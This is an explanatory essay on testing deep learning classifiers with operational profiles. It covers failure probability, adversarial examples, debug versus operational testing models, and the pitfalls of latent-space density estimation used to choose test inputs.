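# Testing deep learning models where they will be used: test generation guided by operational profiles

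## Operational profiles, failure probability and adversarial examples

An operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs that software will receive in use. Software engineers have used these profiles since the 1980s to choose tests and estimate how often a program will fail. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to do the same for deep learning models, which are many-layered neural networks trained on large numbers of examples to do tasks such as recognising images and producing text. A change to an input that is too small for a person to notice can turn a network's right answer into a wrong one. A computer search can find many such failures, but users will never meet most of them. Profile-guided testing directs the search towards inputs that users are likely to send, in the hope that failures found there matter more for reliability. That hope is justified only if users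 would have met those failures and if repairing them makes the system fail less often.

### Musa's profiles and the probability of failure

Operational profiles come from the software reliability work of John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Nobody can test every combination of inputs to a sizeable program, so Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, told testers to choose inputs in proportion to use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, turned this into a systematic procedure. One advantage is that if testing has to stop early, the most used functions will already have been tested the most. A profile can be a plain table of operations and their probabilities, which add up to 1. The table Musa (1999) drew up for a telephone-forwarding product includes probabilities of 0.15 for processing a fax call, 0.18 for one kind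 of voice call and 0.17 for another.

Failures in testing can be a very poor guide to failures in use. Musa and Ackerman describe a case in which Hewlett-Packard engineers used the built-in software of a new computer terminal much more intensively than any customer would, and tried to make it fail. They estimated that the failure rate under test was 47,805 times the rate in the terminal's first nine months on the market.

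We can speak of a program's probability of failing even though the same input always produces the same result. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next arrive, and this uncertainty is enough to make probabilities necessary.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, put the definition exactly. Let Q(t) be the probability that the next input is t, so that the values of Q over all possible inputs add up to 1. The failure probability per demand, written θ here, is the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails:

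θ = Σ Q(t), summed over every failing input t

If each input is independent of the one before, the chance of getting through N inputs without a failure is (1 − θ)^N.

Take an invented example, a program that reads handwritten digits on payment slips. Most amounts are round, so 40% of the digits are zeros and only 2% are sevens, while the other eight digits make up the remaining 58%. The program misreads 1% of the zeros, 20% of the sevens and 0.5% of the rest. Adding up the probability of the failing images gives

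θ = 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.58 × 0.005 = 0.0109

In use, the program misclassifies about one digit in 92, and a run of 100 digits has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing no error. Zeros and sevens each contribute 0.004 to the error rate, although the program is twenty times more likely to misclassify a seven. On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of every digit, the error rate is 2.5%, more than double the rate in use, and sevens account for four errors in five. A tester who relied on that count would put all the effort into sevens, although fixing the errors on zeros would reduce the error rate in use by the same amount.

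Balanced sets are common in machine learning. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers want a model to do well on every category and often do not know the future profile at training time. For classifiers, the paper renames θ the "probability of misclassification per input" and notes that ordinary test accuracy estimates it only if the test set resembles what users will send.

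Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that the definition weighs failures only by frequency, so a misreading that costs someone a thousand pounds counts the same as a harmless one unless the tester calculates θ separately for serious failures. They also acknowledge that in many applications a profile giving a probability to every input is far too detailed to obtain. The problem is worse for images, because even a small grey picture can take more forms than anyone could list.

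### Small changes that alter the answer

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (or three if the picture is in colour), scaled here from 0 for black to 1 for white. It gives every possible label a score and predicts the label with the highest score.

The norm ball of radius ε around a picture is the set of all pictures that differ from it by at most a small amount ε. The norm is the rule for measuring that difference, in this case the largest difference in any one pixel. If a model classifies the original picture correctly but gives a different label to another picture in the ball, that other picture is an adversarial example. An attacker can create one deliberately, but a speck of dust or a change in the light can also produce one. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), one of the main attempts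 to put profile guidance into practice, used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

We can judge the model's robustness around a picture by whether the ball contains any adversarial example, or by the share of the ball that the model labels correctly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, prefer the share, for two good reasons. A yes-or-no test treats a ball with a single adversarial example like a ball full of them. Every practical application also tolerates some risk, so nobody needs to prove that the probability of a wrong label is exactly zero. Local robustness in this sense is the probability that the model gives the right label to a picture drawn at random from the ball.

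To draw pictures at random from the ball, the tester has to choose how they are distributed. Zhao and colleagues assume that all are equally likely, because they conjecture that only noise separates inputs so close together. They also require the classifier's answers to be right, not just consistent, since a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is unaffected by small perturbations but useless.

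### Where the right answer comes from

All of this assumes that someone knows the correct label. Testers call the source of this label the test oracle, and Frankl and colleagues assume a perfect one that detects every failure. A few lines of code can serve as the oracle for a program that sorts lists. The test oracle problem arises with pictures because the oracle is usually a person, and a search that generates thousands of new pictures soon exceeds the budget for human labelling.

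Testers usually give a new picture the label of its seed, the existing picture from which the search started. This works only if the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, so the choice of radius matters. Later testers justify the practice by citing *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). For four collections of pictures, the paper measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest one with a different label. The collections included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

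| Collection | Usual radius | Smallest distance between differently labelled pictures | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For SVHN, the figure holds once three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257 are removed. Restricted ImageNet has a similarly small number of bad images.

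If the smallest distance between pictures with different labels is 2r, an altered picture less than r away from its seed, a particular 3, must be more than r away from every 4, 5 or 8 in the collection. Otherwise the 3 and one of those digits would be less than 2r apart. The altered picture is therefore still closer to its seed than to any picture with another label, so testers treat it as a 3.

That last step is an assumption about pictures that nobody has looked at. The measurements describe existing collections. Yang and colleagues call these collections "quite clean" and acknowledge that with unlimited data the classes might be much closer together. *OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar separation in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so the pattern is not limited to the first four collections. But it does not hold for every kind of data. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in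 Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), five of thirteen datasets contained examples with very similar features and different labels, mostly where the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values, which can make different cases look alike.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) report a more troubling experiment on MNIST itself in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They tried to change the digit people see while staying inside the ball. For each picture, their program found a similar-looking picture of a different digit, rotated or shifted it slightly to fit, and altered the original towards it. They counted a success when more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label. With no pixel changed by more than 0.3, inside the half-distance of 0.369, the program succeeded on 21% of the pictures and changes made by hand succeeded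 on 26%. At 0.4, just outside the half-distance, the rates were 37% and 88%.

So a radius of half the distance between classes does not guarantee that a new image keeps its label. The radius of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues used on MNIST leaves a much wider margin, and a search for the model's mistakes is not designed to redraw the digit, so inherited labels are probably safe there. But the small radius also excludes changes that a reader would ignore. Moving a digit one pixel to the side can turn a black pixel white, which puts the new image at distance 1, far outside any of these radii. Much of the variation between real users' handwriting must be of this sort, and a search confined to the radius cannot reach it.

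### Operational adversarial examples

Until about 2021, there was little overlap between research on testing by operational profile and research on adversarial examples. Testing by operational profile was established practice for ordinary software and was supported by industry standards. For machine learning, Dong and colleagues judged it to be "still in its infancy". They knew of only two studies that explicitly considered the profile in testing, and both aimed to measure accuracy with less effort. People who searched for adversarial examples mostly tried to find as many as possible.

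Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, objected that this devotes the testing budget to failures that users would meet very rarely or not at all. They proposed to look for operational adversarial examples, meaning those with a relatively high chance of occurring in future operation, but did not say how high. Being likely to occur in operation is a stricter requirement than looking natural. For example, a seven with a bar through its stem looks natural, but a digit reader will seldom see one where hardly anyone writes it that way.

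Zhao and colleagues also left out malicious attackers, whose behaviour they saw no good way to describe with a probability distribution. An attacker picks an input because the model fails on it, however rare that input is among ordinary users, so a model that does well by Zhao and colleagues' standard may still be easy to attack.

Drawing tests at random from the profile would respect it perfectly, but it finds failures slowly. The digit reader above would yield one in about 92 tries, and a good model far fewer. Zhao and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the profile and add knowledge of where the model is fragile. Their plan is a loop of five steps:

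1. Learn the operational profile, if necessary with the help of simulation and artificially varied data, and build a set of inputs that represents it.
2. Sample seeds from that set, giving more weight to those that are both likely in use and likely to have failures nearby.
3. Search around each seed for adversarial examples. The gradient of the model's loss (the direction of change that raises its error fastest) steers the search, and a measure of naturalness keeps the results realistic.
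4. Retrain the model on the failures, taking account of how likely they are in use.
5. Assess the reliability of the retrained model, use the result to adjust the sampling and the search, and go back to the second step until the model is reliable enough.

The third step uses naturalness, a score for how realistic a picture looks, as a substitute for the picture's probability within its region. Ideally the profile would give the probability of every picture, but in practice it may give probabilities only for whole regions.

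For the last step, the group already had a preliminary method, described in Zhao and colleagues' paper on assessing reliability. It divides the input space into small cells, estimates the share of wrong answers in each, and adds up those shares weighted by each cell's probability. This is the same sum as for θ, but with a cell's failure share (one minus its local robustness) replacing the right-or-wrong result for each input. On MNIST, the plain average over cells was 10.7% and the weighted figure was 3.7%, compared with an ordinary test error of 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, weighting only lowered the figure from 23.8% to 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%. These figures are rough because the method covered only the most likely cells and took its profile from the datasets themselves rather than from records of use.

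Zhao and colleagues presented their five-step plan without experiments. They hoped to show that their loop would reach a given level of reliability with significantly fewer test cases than existing methods. To do so, they would have to find failures in the frequently used parts of the input space and show that the retrained model fails less often on the inputs people send.

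## Why counting failures misleads

Zhao and colleagues assumed that finding a failure users often meet improves reliability more than finding one they rarely meet. Frankl and colleagues had already worked out how much this matters for ordinary software by comparing two ways of testing. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and waits for failures. In debug testing, the tester looks for inputs that seem likely to cause failures, such as extreme values, regardless of how often they occur in use. A search for adversarial examples that ignores the profile is a form of debug testing.

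Most of the software industry relied on debug testing. Frankl and colleagues reported that only a small minority of organisations tested by simulating normal use. The Cleanroom development method largely did without debug testing, and the testing expert Boris Beizer attacked it for creating false confidence. Earlier theoretical work had not settled the dispute, partly because it mostly compared the methods' chances of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead asked how often the program would fail in use once the testers repaired everything they found. They called this delivered reliability.

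### The failure probability left after testing

Many different changes to the code can fix the same misbehaviour, so two teams may disagree about what the fault was. Frankl and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping failing inputs into failure regions. A failure region is a set of inputs that all stop failing after the same repair. Its failure rate, q, is the chance that one input drawn in use falls in the region, which depends on the users. Its detection rate, d, is the chance that one test falls in the region, which depends on the tester's method.

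Suppose a program has m failure regions and the tester runs T tests. One test misses region i with probability 1 − d_i, so all T tests miss it with probability (1 − d_i)^T. If they all miss, the region survives and still contributes q_i to the failure probability. If any test hits it, the repair reduces that contribution to zero. The region's expected contribution after testing is therefore q_i(1 − d_i)^T, and adding up the regions gives the expected failure probability of the repaired program:

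E(θ) = Σ q_i(1 − d_i)^T, summed over all m regions

Operational testing draws its inputs from the profile, so each detection rate equals the failure rate:

E(θ) = Σ q_i(1 − q_i)^T

With only one region, debug testing does better whenever d is greater than q. With several, it is sure to do better when d is greater than q for every region. Frankl and colleagues suspected that people who trust debug testing usually have this second case in mind, and called it a very strong assumption. A search that is better than random use at finding some regions and worse at finding others may do better or worse overall, depending on which regions users hit most.

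The operational formula also limits how much any one region can add to the expected failure probability left after testing. Tests will almost certainly find a region with a high q, and a region with a very low q adds little even if they miss it. The most a region can add is about 0.37/T, when q is about 1/T. Debug testing has no such limit, because d can be tiny for a region that users hit often.

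These formulas compare equal numbers of tests, but some tests can take more effort than others. For a single region and small rates, Frankl and colleagues showed that debug testing is better if d times the number of debug tests the budget allows exceeds q times the number of operational tests it allows. If searching around one seed takes as much computation as running 50 random inputs, the search must be more than 50 times as likely as one random input to hit the region. Labelling can favour debug testing, because an input found near a seed can reuse the seed's label, while a new picture from users has to be labelled separately.

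### Where a retrained network departs from the model

Besides a perfect oracle, the model assumes that failure regions do not overlap. It also assumes perfect repair, meaning that every failure the tester sees leads to a change that removes the whole region and creates no new failures. Finally, it assumes that all testers make the same repair, whichever method exposed the failure. Frankl and colleagues doubted this last assumption even for ordinary programs, because how a tester finds a failure influences their guess about its cause.

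Perfect repair is the most doubtful assumption for a neural network. A programmer can often fix a fault by changing a single line, but retraining usually adjusts many of the network's internal weights together, so it may leave part of a failure region in place or cause failures elsewhere. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, cites experiments in which even programmers' corrections were faulty one time in seven.

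A network's failure regions are also hard to determine. Retraining on one misread seven might teach the network to read only that picture, or every seven written with the same slant. The result depends on the other training examples and the training settings, so nobody can list the regions before choosing how to retrain. Two repairs may also correct the network's output on some of the same inputs, so the regions overlap and the simple sum counts those inputs twice.

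An imperfect oracle can also do harm. Retraining the network on a picture like one of Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, with its seed's label, would teach the network a mistake.

Even if all these doubts are justified, correcting a set of inputs can reduce θ by no more than the total probability of those inputs in use, whatever the method of repair. Correcting a long list of failures may therefore reduce θ very little if those inputs are rare in use.

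### One likely failure and a hundred rare ones

Take an invented program with 101 failure regions. Users hit one of them once in a thousand inputs (q = 0.001) and each of the other hundred once in a million (q = 0.000001). The failure probability before testing is 0.0011. Three testers run 2,000 tests each:

- The debug tester's search is equally good at finding every region, with d = 0.0005.
- The operational tester draws inputs from the profile.
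- The third tester aims only at the likely region, with d = 0.01 there and zero everywhere else.

| Tester | Expected number of regions removed | Expected failure probability left |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | 64 | 0.00040 |
| Operational | 1 | 0.00024 |
| Aimed at the likely region | 1 | 0.00010 |

At the start, about one debug test in 20 fails, compared with one operational test in 900, so counting failures would strongly favour the debug tester. But that tester has a 37% chance of missing the likely region, which accounts for ten-elevenths of the original failure probability. The operational tester's chance of missing it is under 14%. Removing all the rare regions would reduce the failure probability by only 0.0001.

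Frankl and colleagues call an extreme version of this the "debugger's nightmare", in which the tester keeps finding and repairing failures, apparently with great success, but the program hardly becomes more reliable.

Data from IBM suggest that real programs can be this uneven. In a 1984 study, Edward Adams examined the faults behind failures in the company's software. According to Hatton, about 2% of the faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third of all faults practically never caused one. Correcting faults from that third would have done almost nothing for users.

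Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report a related pattern in two releases of a large commercial system, which they divided into hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no failures in use. This may be because testers had examined those modules thoroughly and removed their faults, but Fenton and Neil could not check this without a record of how much testing each module received. Either way, the number of faults found before release poorly predicted which modules would fail afterwards.

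Both sets of data come from conventional code, but a neural network's failures may be spread more evenly. If every region had the same failure rate, the number of regions removed would be a good measure of progress. The count misleads when failure rates differ widely and the search tends to find regions that rarely cause failures.

### How strongly to favour likely failures

In the invented example, aiming only at the likely region gave the best result after 2,000 tests. But this strategy can never reduce the failure probability below 0.0001, because it never finds the other hundred regions. The debug tester would overtake it after about 4,800 tests. A good search should therefore favour likely failures without ignoring the rest.

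Frankl and colleagues worked out the best balance by fixing the sum of all the detection rates at a constant, K. They then imagined moving some of this total from one region to another to see whether the expected failure probability would fall. Under the best allocation, any two regions i and j that receive some of the total satisfy

q_i(1 − d_i)^(T−1) = q_j(1 − d_j)^(T−1)

Each side is a region's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the other T − 1 tests all miss it. This product measures how much a small increase in the region's detection rate would help. If one side were larger, moving some effort to that region would improve the result.

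With a single test, no other test can find the region, so only q matters and all the effort should go to the region with the highest failure rate. With more tests, another test will probably have found that region already, so extra effort helps more elsewhere. As the number of tests grows without limit, the best detection rates all approach K/m, an equal share for each region. A less likely region should never have a higher detection rate than a more likely one.

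In the invented example, the debug tester's detection rates add up to 0.0505. The best way to divide that total changes with the number of tests:

| Number of tests | Best d for the likely region | Best d for each rare region | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 134 | 0.0505 | 0 | all effort on the likely region |
| 2,000 | 0.0039 | 0.00047 | 8.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.00084 | 0.00050 | 1.7 |

With 2,000 tests, the best division leaves an expected failure probability of 0.00004, a tenth of what the debug tester left by treating all regions equally. Yet it removes about 62 regions, compared with the debug tester's 64, so two searches with similar counts can result in very different reliability.

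The likely region's failure rate is a thousand times that of each rare one, but with 2,000 tests its detection rate should be only about eight times as high. For small detection rates, the best difference between two regions is roughly

d_1 − d_2 ≈ ln(q_1/q_2) / T

Because of the logarithm, the difference grows slowly even when one region is vastly more likely than another. An effective search that weights inputs strictly by their probability in use will therefore concentrate too heavily on the most likely ones. Concentrating makes more sense when the search is weak. If the detection rates added up to only 0.0011, as they do in operational testing of this program, the first 6,300 or so tests should all go to the likely region.

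Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed total is artificial. Directing a search towards common inputs may reduce the number of failures found, for instance if the model seldom fails on them because it saw many in training. The tester also has to judge the probability of a whole region, which is harder than judging that of a single input. A region containing thousands of individually unusual pictures may cause more failures in use than one containing a single common picture.

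Real testers can also change what they test as they learn, whereas the formula fixes the detection rates in advance. They can start with the most likely inputs and widen the search once those stop causing failures, as Zhao and colleagues' loop allows.

Frankl and colleagues constructed an example in which the better method changes partway through testing. A program has 20 failure regions, each in a separate part of the input space. Users hit one region with probability 0.001 and each of the others with probability 0.0001. The debug tester divides the tests equally among the 20 parts. A test in the part containing the likeliest region finds that region with probability 0.05, while a test in any other part finds its region with probability only 0.00001.

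| Number of tests | Expected failure probability after debug testing | Expected failure probability after operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

Debug testing is ahead at 400 tests because it is good at finding the one region that matters most. It falls behind after about 1,318 tests because both methods will soon have removed that region and debug testing can hardly find anything else. After 10,000 tests, operational testing leaves only seven regions on average, while debug testing still leaves all 19 of the less likely ones.

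The example also shows that counting failures can mislead. At 400 tests, the operational tester is slightly more likely to have seen at least one failure (69% against 64%), even though the debug tester leaves the program more reliable. Frankl and colleagues had to choose the numbers carefully to produce this result, and the advantage was small. They found it much easier to construct cases in which debug testing found more failures but left a clearly worse program. They concluded that counting failures is more likely to mislead a debug tester than an operational one.

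### The chance of reaching a reliability target

The formulas so far give averages, but a developer delivers one program and may need it to meet a fixed standard. Another of Frankl and colleagues' examples has one large failure region, with q = 0.01, and five small ones, each with q = 0.001. To reach the target failure probability of 0.01 or less, the tester must remove either the large region or all five small ones. The operational tester makes six random draws. The debug tester runs one test in each of six parts of the input space and has only a 1% chance of finding the large region.

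If the debug tester is certain to find every small region, the program is certain to meet the target. If it has a 70% chance of finding each one, the chance of meeting the target drops to 18%. At 50%, the chance is only 4%, below the operational tester's 6%, because the debug tester rarely finds all the small regions. It still has about a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, and it leaves a lower failure probability on average than the operational tester (0.0124 against 0.0144).

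Testers usually choose a method before they know which failures a program contains, so a method that works well on most programs may do badly on the one they are testing. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, modelled this additional uncertainty with a list of mistakes that developers might make, each with its own probability of being present and its own failure rate.

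Their main example has ten possible large regions, each with a failure rate of 0.002 and a 10% chance of being present. It also has 20 possible small regions, each with a failure rate of 0.00002 and a 90% chance of being present. The average program therefore starts with one large region and 18 small ones. On each test, the debug tester has a probability of 0.000135 of finding any given region that is present.

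The debug tester's first test is slightly more likely to expose a failure than the operational tester's (0.00256 against 0.00236). But the operational tester's first test reduces the expected failure rate by more than twelve times as much, because the failures it exposes are mostly in large regions. The debug tester catches up on average only after 16,384 tests:

| Number of tests | Average failure rate, operational | Average failure rate, debug | Programs with a large region left, operational | Programs with a large region left, debug |
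|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00236 | 0.00236 | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.00031 | 0.00078 | almost none | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | almost none | 10% |
| 32,768 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 | almost none | 1.2% |

At 16,384 tests the averages are equal, but the programs are very different. The operational tester has almost certainly removed every large region, but each program still contains some small ones. Most of the debug tester's programs are better than that, but about one in ten still has a large region and fails about as often as the average untested program. Even at 32,768 tests, when debug testing is far better on average, 1.2% of its programs still have a large region.

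Debug testing is the better choice at that stage for a developer who wants the lowest average failure rate, but one who needs every program to meet a standard might prefer operational testing. Pizza and Strigini present their wider conclusions as conjectures because they studied only a few examples. They also assumed that the debug tester detects every region at the same rate, which they did not consider typical. A search that was better at finding large regions would leave fewer bad programs.

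In a second example, they gave the debug tester a much greater advantage. The tester knows exactly where all 52 possible failure regions are and needs only one test to check each, but does not know which regions are present or how often users would hit them, so the order of checking is random. Ten of the possible regions are large, with a failure rate of 0.08, and the other 42 have a failure rate of 0.001.

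After 52 tests, the debug tester has removed every failure. But operational testing is better on average until the fortieth test, because it tends to find the large regions early. At the fortieth test, the averages are equal, and 21% of the debug-tested programs still have at least one large region, compared with 3.5% of the operationally tested ones. If the debug tester had known which regions were large, ten tests would have been enough to remove them all.

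## Estimating how likely an input is

A tester who wants to favour likely failures has to know which inputs are likely. Musa could give each kind of telephone call a probability, but nobody can do that for every possible picture. Huang and colleagues therefore begin their method, hierarchical distribution-aware (HDA) testing, by compressing each picture into a few numbers and measuring how closely other pictures surround it. This gives a density, or probability per unit of volume. Converting this density into the chance that users will send such a picture takes further assumptions, several of them doubtful.

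### From pictures to a density

Each MNIST picture in the experiments has 1,024 pixels, and each picture from CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, has 12,288 colour values. In a space with that many dimensions, even a large training set is too sparse for anyone to estimate its density well, so the pictures have to be compressed first.

Huang and colleagues do this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the picture from the code. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, rather than a single value. Training gives equal weight to making the rebuilt picture resemble the original and keeping the codes close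 to a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A kernel density estimator then averages the Gaussians of all n training pictures. The density at a point z in the latent space is

Pr(z) ≈ (1/n) Σ K(z − μ_i), summed over all n training pictures

where K is a Gaussian curve whose width is the σ that the encoder gave to picture i. Each training picture adds a small hill at its own code, and the density is high where many hills overlap. To score a new picture, the tester encodes it and reads off the density at its code.

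Suppose an invented latent space has one dimension and three training pictures, with codes 1.0, 1.2 and 4.0. If every σ is 0.5, the density is 0.52 midway between the first two pictures and 0.27 at the third, so the first two count as more likely. But if the encoder gives the third picture a σ of 0.1, its hill becomes narrower and taller, the density there rises to 1.33, and the isolated picture looks like the most likely of the three. This sensitivity to σ grows with the number of dimensions. In 32 dimensions, halving all of a picture's standard deviations makes its hill about four billion times as high.

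The method is called hierarchical because it splits the distribution of pictures into two levels:

p(x) = ∫ p_l(x | x ∈ η_z) p_g(x ∈ η_z) dz

Here η_z is the set of all pictures with the features z. The global distribution, p_g, describes how common each set of features is. The local distribution, p_l, describes how probability is shared among pictures with the same features but different pixels.

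The density estimate covers only the global level. Training data contain too little pixel-level detail to estimate the local distribution, so Huang and colleagues instead use standard measures of how closely an altered picture resembles its seed. They acknowledge that these measures are not the true local distribution.

Also, the formula covers all pictures that share a code, while HDA searches a norm ball around a seed. Pictures in the ball may have slightly different codes, and pictures with the seed's code may lie far outside the ball. The density at the seed's code is therefore not the probability that a picture falls in the ball.

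### How good the estimate is

Huang and colleagues checked the estimate on five collections of pictures, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They first tested whether similar pictures receive similar codes by sorting the codes into groups with a standard algorithm and comparing the groups with the true labels. They scored the match with the V-measure, which is 1 if the groups match the labels perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, they repeated the test with principal component analysis, an older and simpler way of compressing data.

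They then drew 1,000 random codes from the estimated density, decoded them into pictures and compared these with the training set using the Fréchet distance. This measures how much two sets of pictures differ in the average and spread of their features, so lower is better. The baseline was codes drawn uniformly from the latent space.

| Collection | Latent dimensions | V-measure, principal components | V-measure, autoencoder | Fréchet distance, estimated density | Fréchet distance, uniform sampling |
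|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.507 | 0.565 | 0.395 | 13.745 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 0.508 | 0.594 | 0.936 | 90.235 |
| SVHN | 4 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.961 | 141.134 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.085 | 0.105 | 0.285 | 12.053 |
| CelebA | 32 | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.231 | 8.907 |

The autoencoder beats principal component analysis on every collection, but its groups barely match the labels on SVHN and CIFAR-10. (The SVHN figure is slightly off, because a V-measure must lie between its two components, which were 0.011 and 0.013.) Two SVHN house numbers with neighbouring codes are hardly more likely to show the same digit than any other two. The codes may still record something useful, perhaps wall colour, and the estimated density of wall colours may be accurate. But if users sent far more ones than sevens, these codes would barely reflect it.

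The Fréchet distances look much better, at least 34 times lower than for uniform sampling, but uniform sampling is easy to beat because it often picks codes unlike any the decoder saw in training. The distances also cannot be compared with others in the same paper. The scale must be different, because colour pictures that HDA had altered almost invisibly scored between 55 and 91 against their originals.

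This test is also limited because it evaluates whole samples, while HDA ranks pictures by the density at single points. A good sample shows that the estimate places most of its probability near the training pictures, but not that users are more likely to send pictures with higher density.

Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that kernel density estimators work poorly in high dimensions, but they consider their latent spaces small enough. This is more plausible for 4 dimensions than for 32.

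### The densest place can be almost empty

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is less than 1 in 10^22. Nearly every run of 100 tosses has about 60 heads, because an enormous number of sequences do and only one is all heads.

Densities behave the same way in many dimensions. A standard Gaussian always has its peak at the centre, but there is far more room further out. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point to a theorem that in D dimensions, when D is large, most of the probability lies close to a sphere of radius √D. The effect is already visible at the sizes used for HDA:

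| Latent dimensions | Collections | Chance of falling within distance 2 of the peak | √D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fashion-MNIST, SVHN | 59% | 2.0 |
| 8 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 14% | 2.8 |
| 32 | CelebA | about 1 in 2 billion (5 × 10^-10) | 5.7 |

In 32 dimensions, the density at the peak is about nine million times the density at distance √D, yet almost no points fall near the peak. HDA's estimated density is an average of many Gaussians and may not have exactly this shape, but training pushes the codes towards it.

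Information theorists describe where the probability lies with the typical set. For N independent inputs, this is the set of sequences whose average log-density is close to the average for the whole distribution:

|H + (1/N) Σ log p(x_n)| ≤ ε

H is the entropy, or minus the expected log-density, and ε is a small margin. With enough inputs, almost all the probability falls in this set. An input can therefore be atypical because its density is too high.

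HDA avoids the worst of this problem because it ranks pictures from an existing test set instead of searching for the peak, and the codes of real pictures seldom fall in empty regions. If 10,000 codes followed a standard Gaussian in 32 dimensions, even the code nearest the centre would usually be about 3.2 from it.

Choosing real pictures by density does not make them more representative of use. If the test set reflects use perfectly, testing the 1% of its pictures with the highest density covers 1% of what users send, and so does testing the 1% with the lowest density.

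A better argument for choosing dense seeds is that they have more close neighbours. If retraining on one failure also corrects the pictures around it, a correction in a dense region will help more users. In the terms of Frankl and colleagues' model, the failure region there may have a higher failure rate. The argument requires corrections to spread about equally far, measured in the latent space, in dense and sparse regions, and training an autoencoder does not ensure this.

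### Density depends on how distance is measured

Suppose a camera records the brightness of each scene as a number between 0 and 1, and all values are equally common, so the density is 1 everywhere. A second camera photographs the same scenes but stores the square of the brightness. The density of the squared value y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 at y = 0.01 and 0.5 at y = 1. A dark scene now appears ten times as likely as the brightest, even though the scenes have not changed.

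The probability of any group of scenes stays the same. The first camera gives readings between 0.1 and 0.2 for 10% of scenes, and the second gives readings between 0.01 and 0.04 for the same scenes. Squaring only moves the readings for dark scenes closer together and those for bright scenes further apart.

Changing coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which the change stretches the space around it. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, a suitable change can make any distribution uniform, so that every input has the same density, and that another can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Testing for typicality instead of high density does not solve the problem, since every input passes that test once the distribution is uniform.

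One of their proofs, which is directly relevant to autoencoders, shows that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one, even if the codes must follow a standard Gaussian overall. Training the codes towards a Gaussian therefore does not determine which pictures should count as likely.

Their simplest illustration is a set of 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The blacks are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the whites, so the two have equal density. A method that ranks pixels by density would rank black and white pixels equally, although a black pixel is a thousand times more likely to occur.

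Le Lan and Dinh name two quantities that do not depend on the coordinates. One is the ratio of two densities, such as an input's density in use divided by its density in a background collection that the tester must choose. The other is the probability of a whole region. The tester must also choose the boundaries between regions, but that choice is at least explicit and open to criticism. Zhao and colleagues' cell-by-cell estimate of reliability uses region probabilities.

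These results show what could go wrong, but an encoder trained on real pictures may never produce such awkward coordinates. In practice, separately trained models often agree on which pictures have high density, although what they agree on is a problem.

### Models that prefer simple pictures

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that unfamiliar inputs can have a higher density than familiar ones, though many researchers had hoped to detect unfamiliar inputs by their low density. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, and it assigned a higher density to house numbers from SVHN, which it had never seen, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow is a flow, a type of model that turns a picture reversibly into a code of the same size.

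The scores are in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. CIFAR-10's test pictures averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values in a picture, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2^3,300 in density. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, but a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than house numbers. Variational autoencoders and a model that predicts pictures pixel by pixel behaved like Glow.

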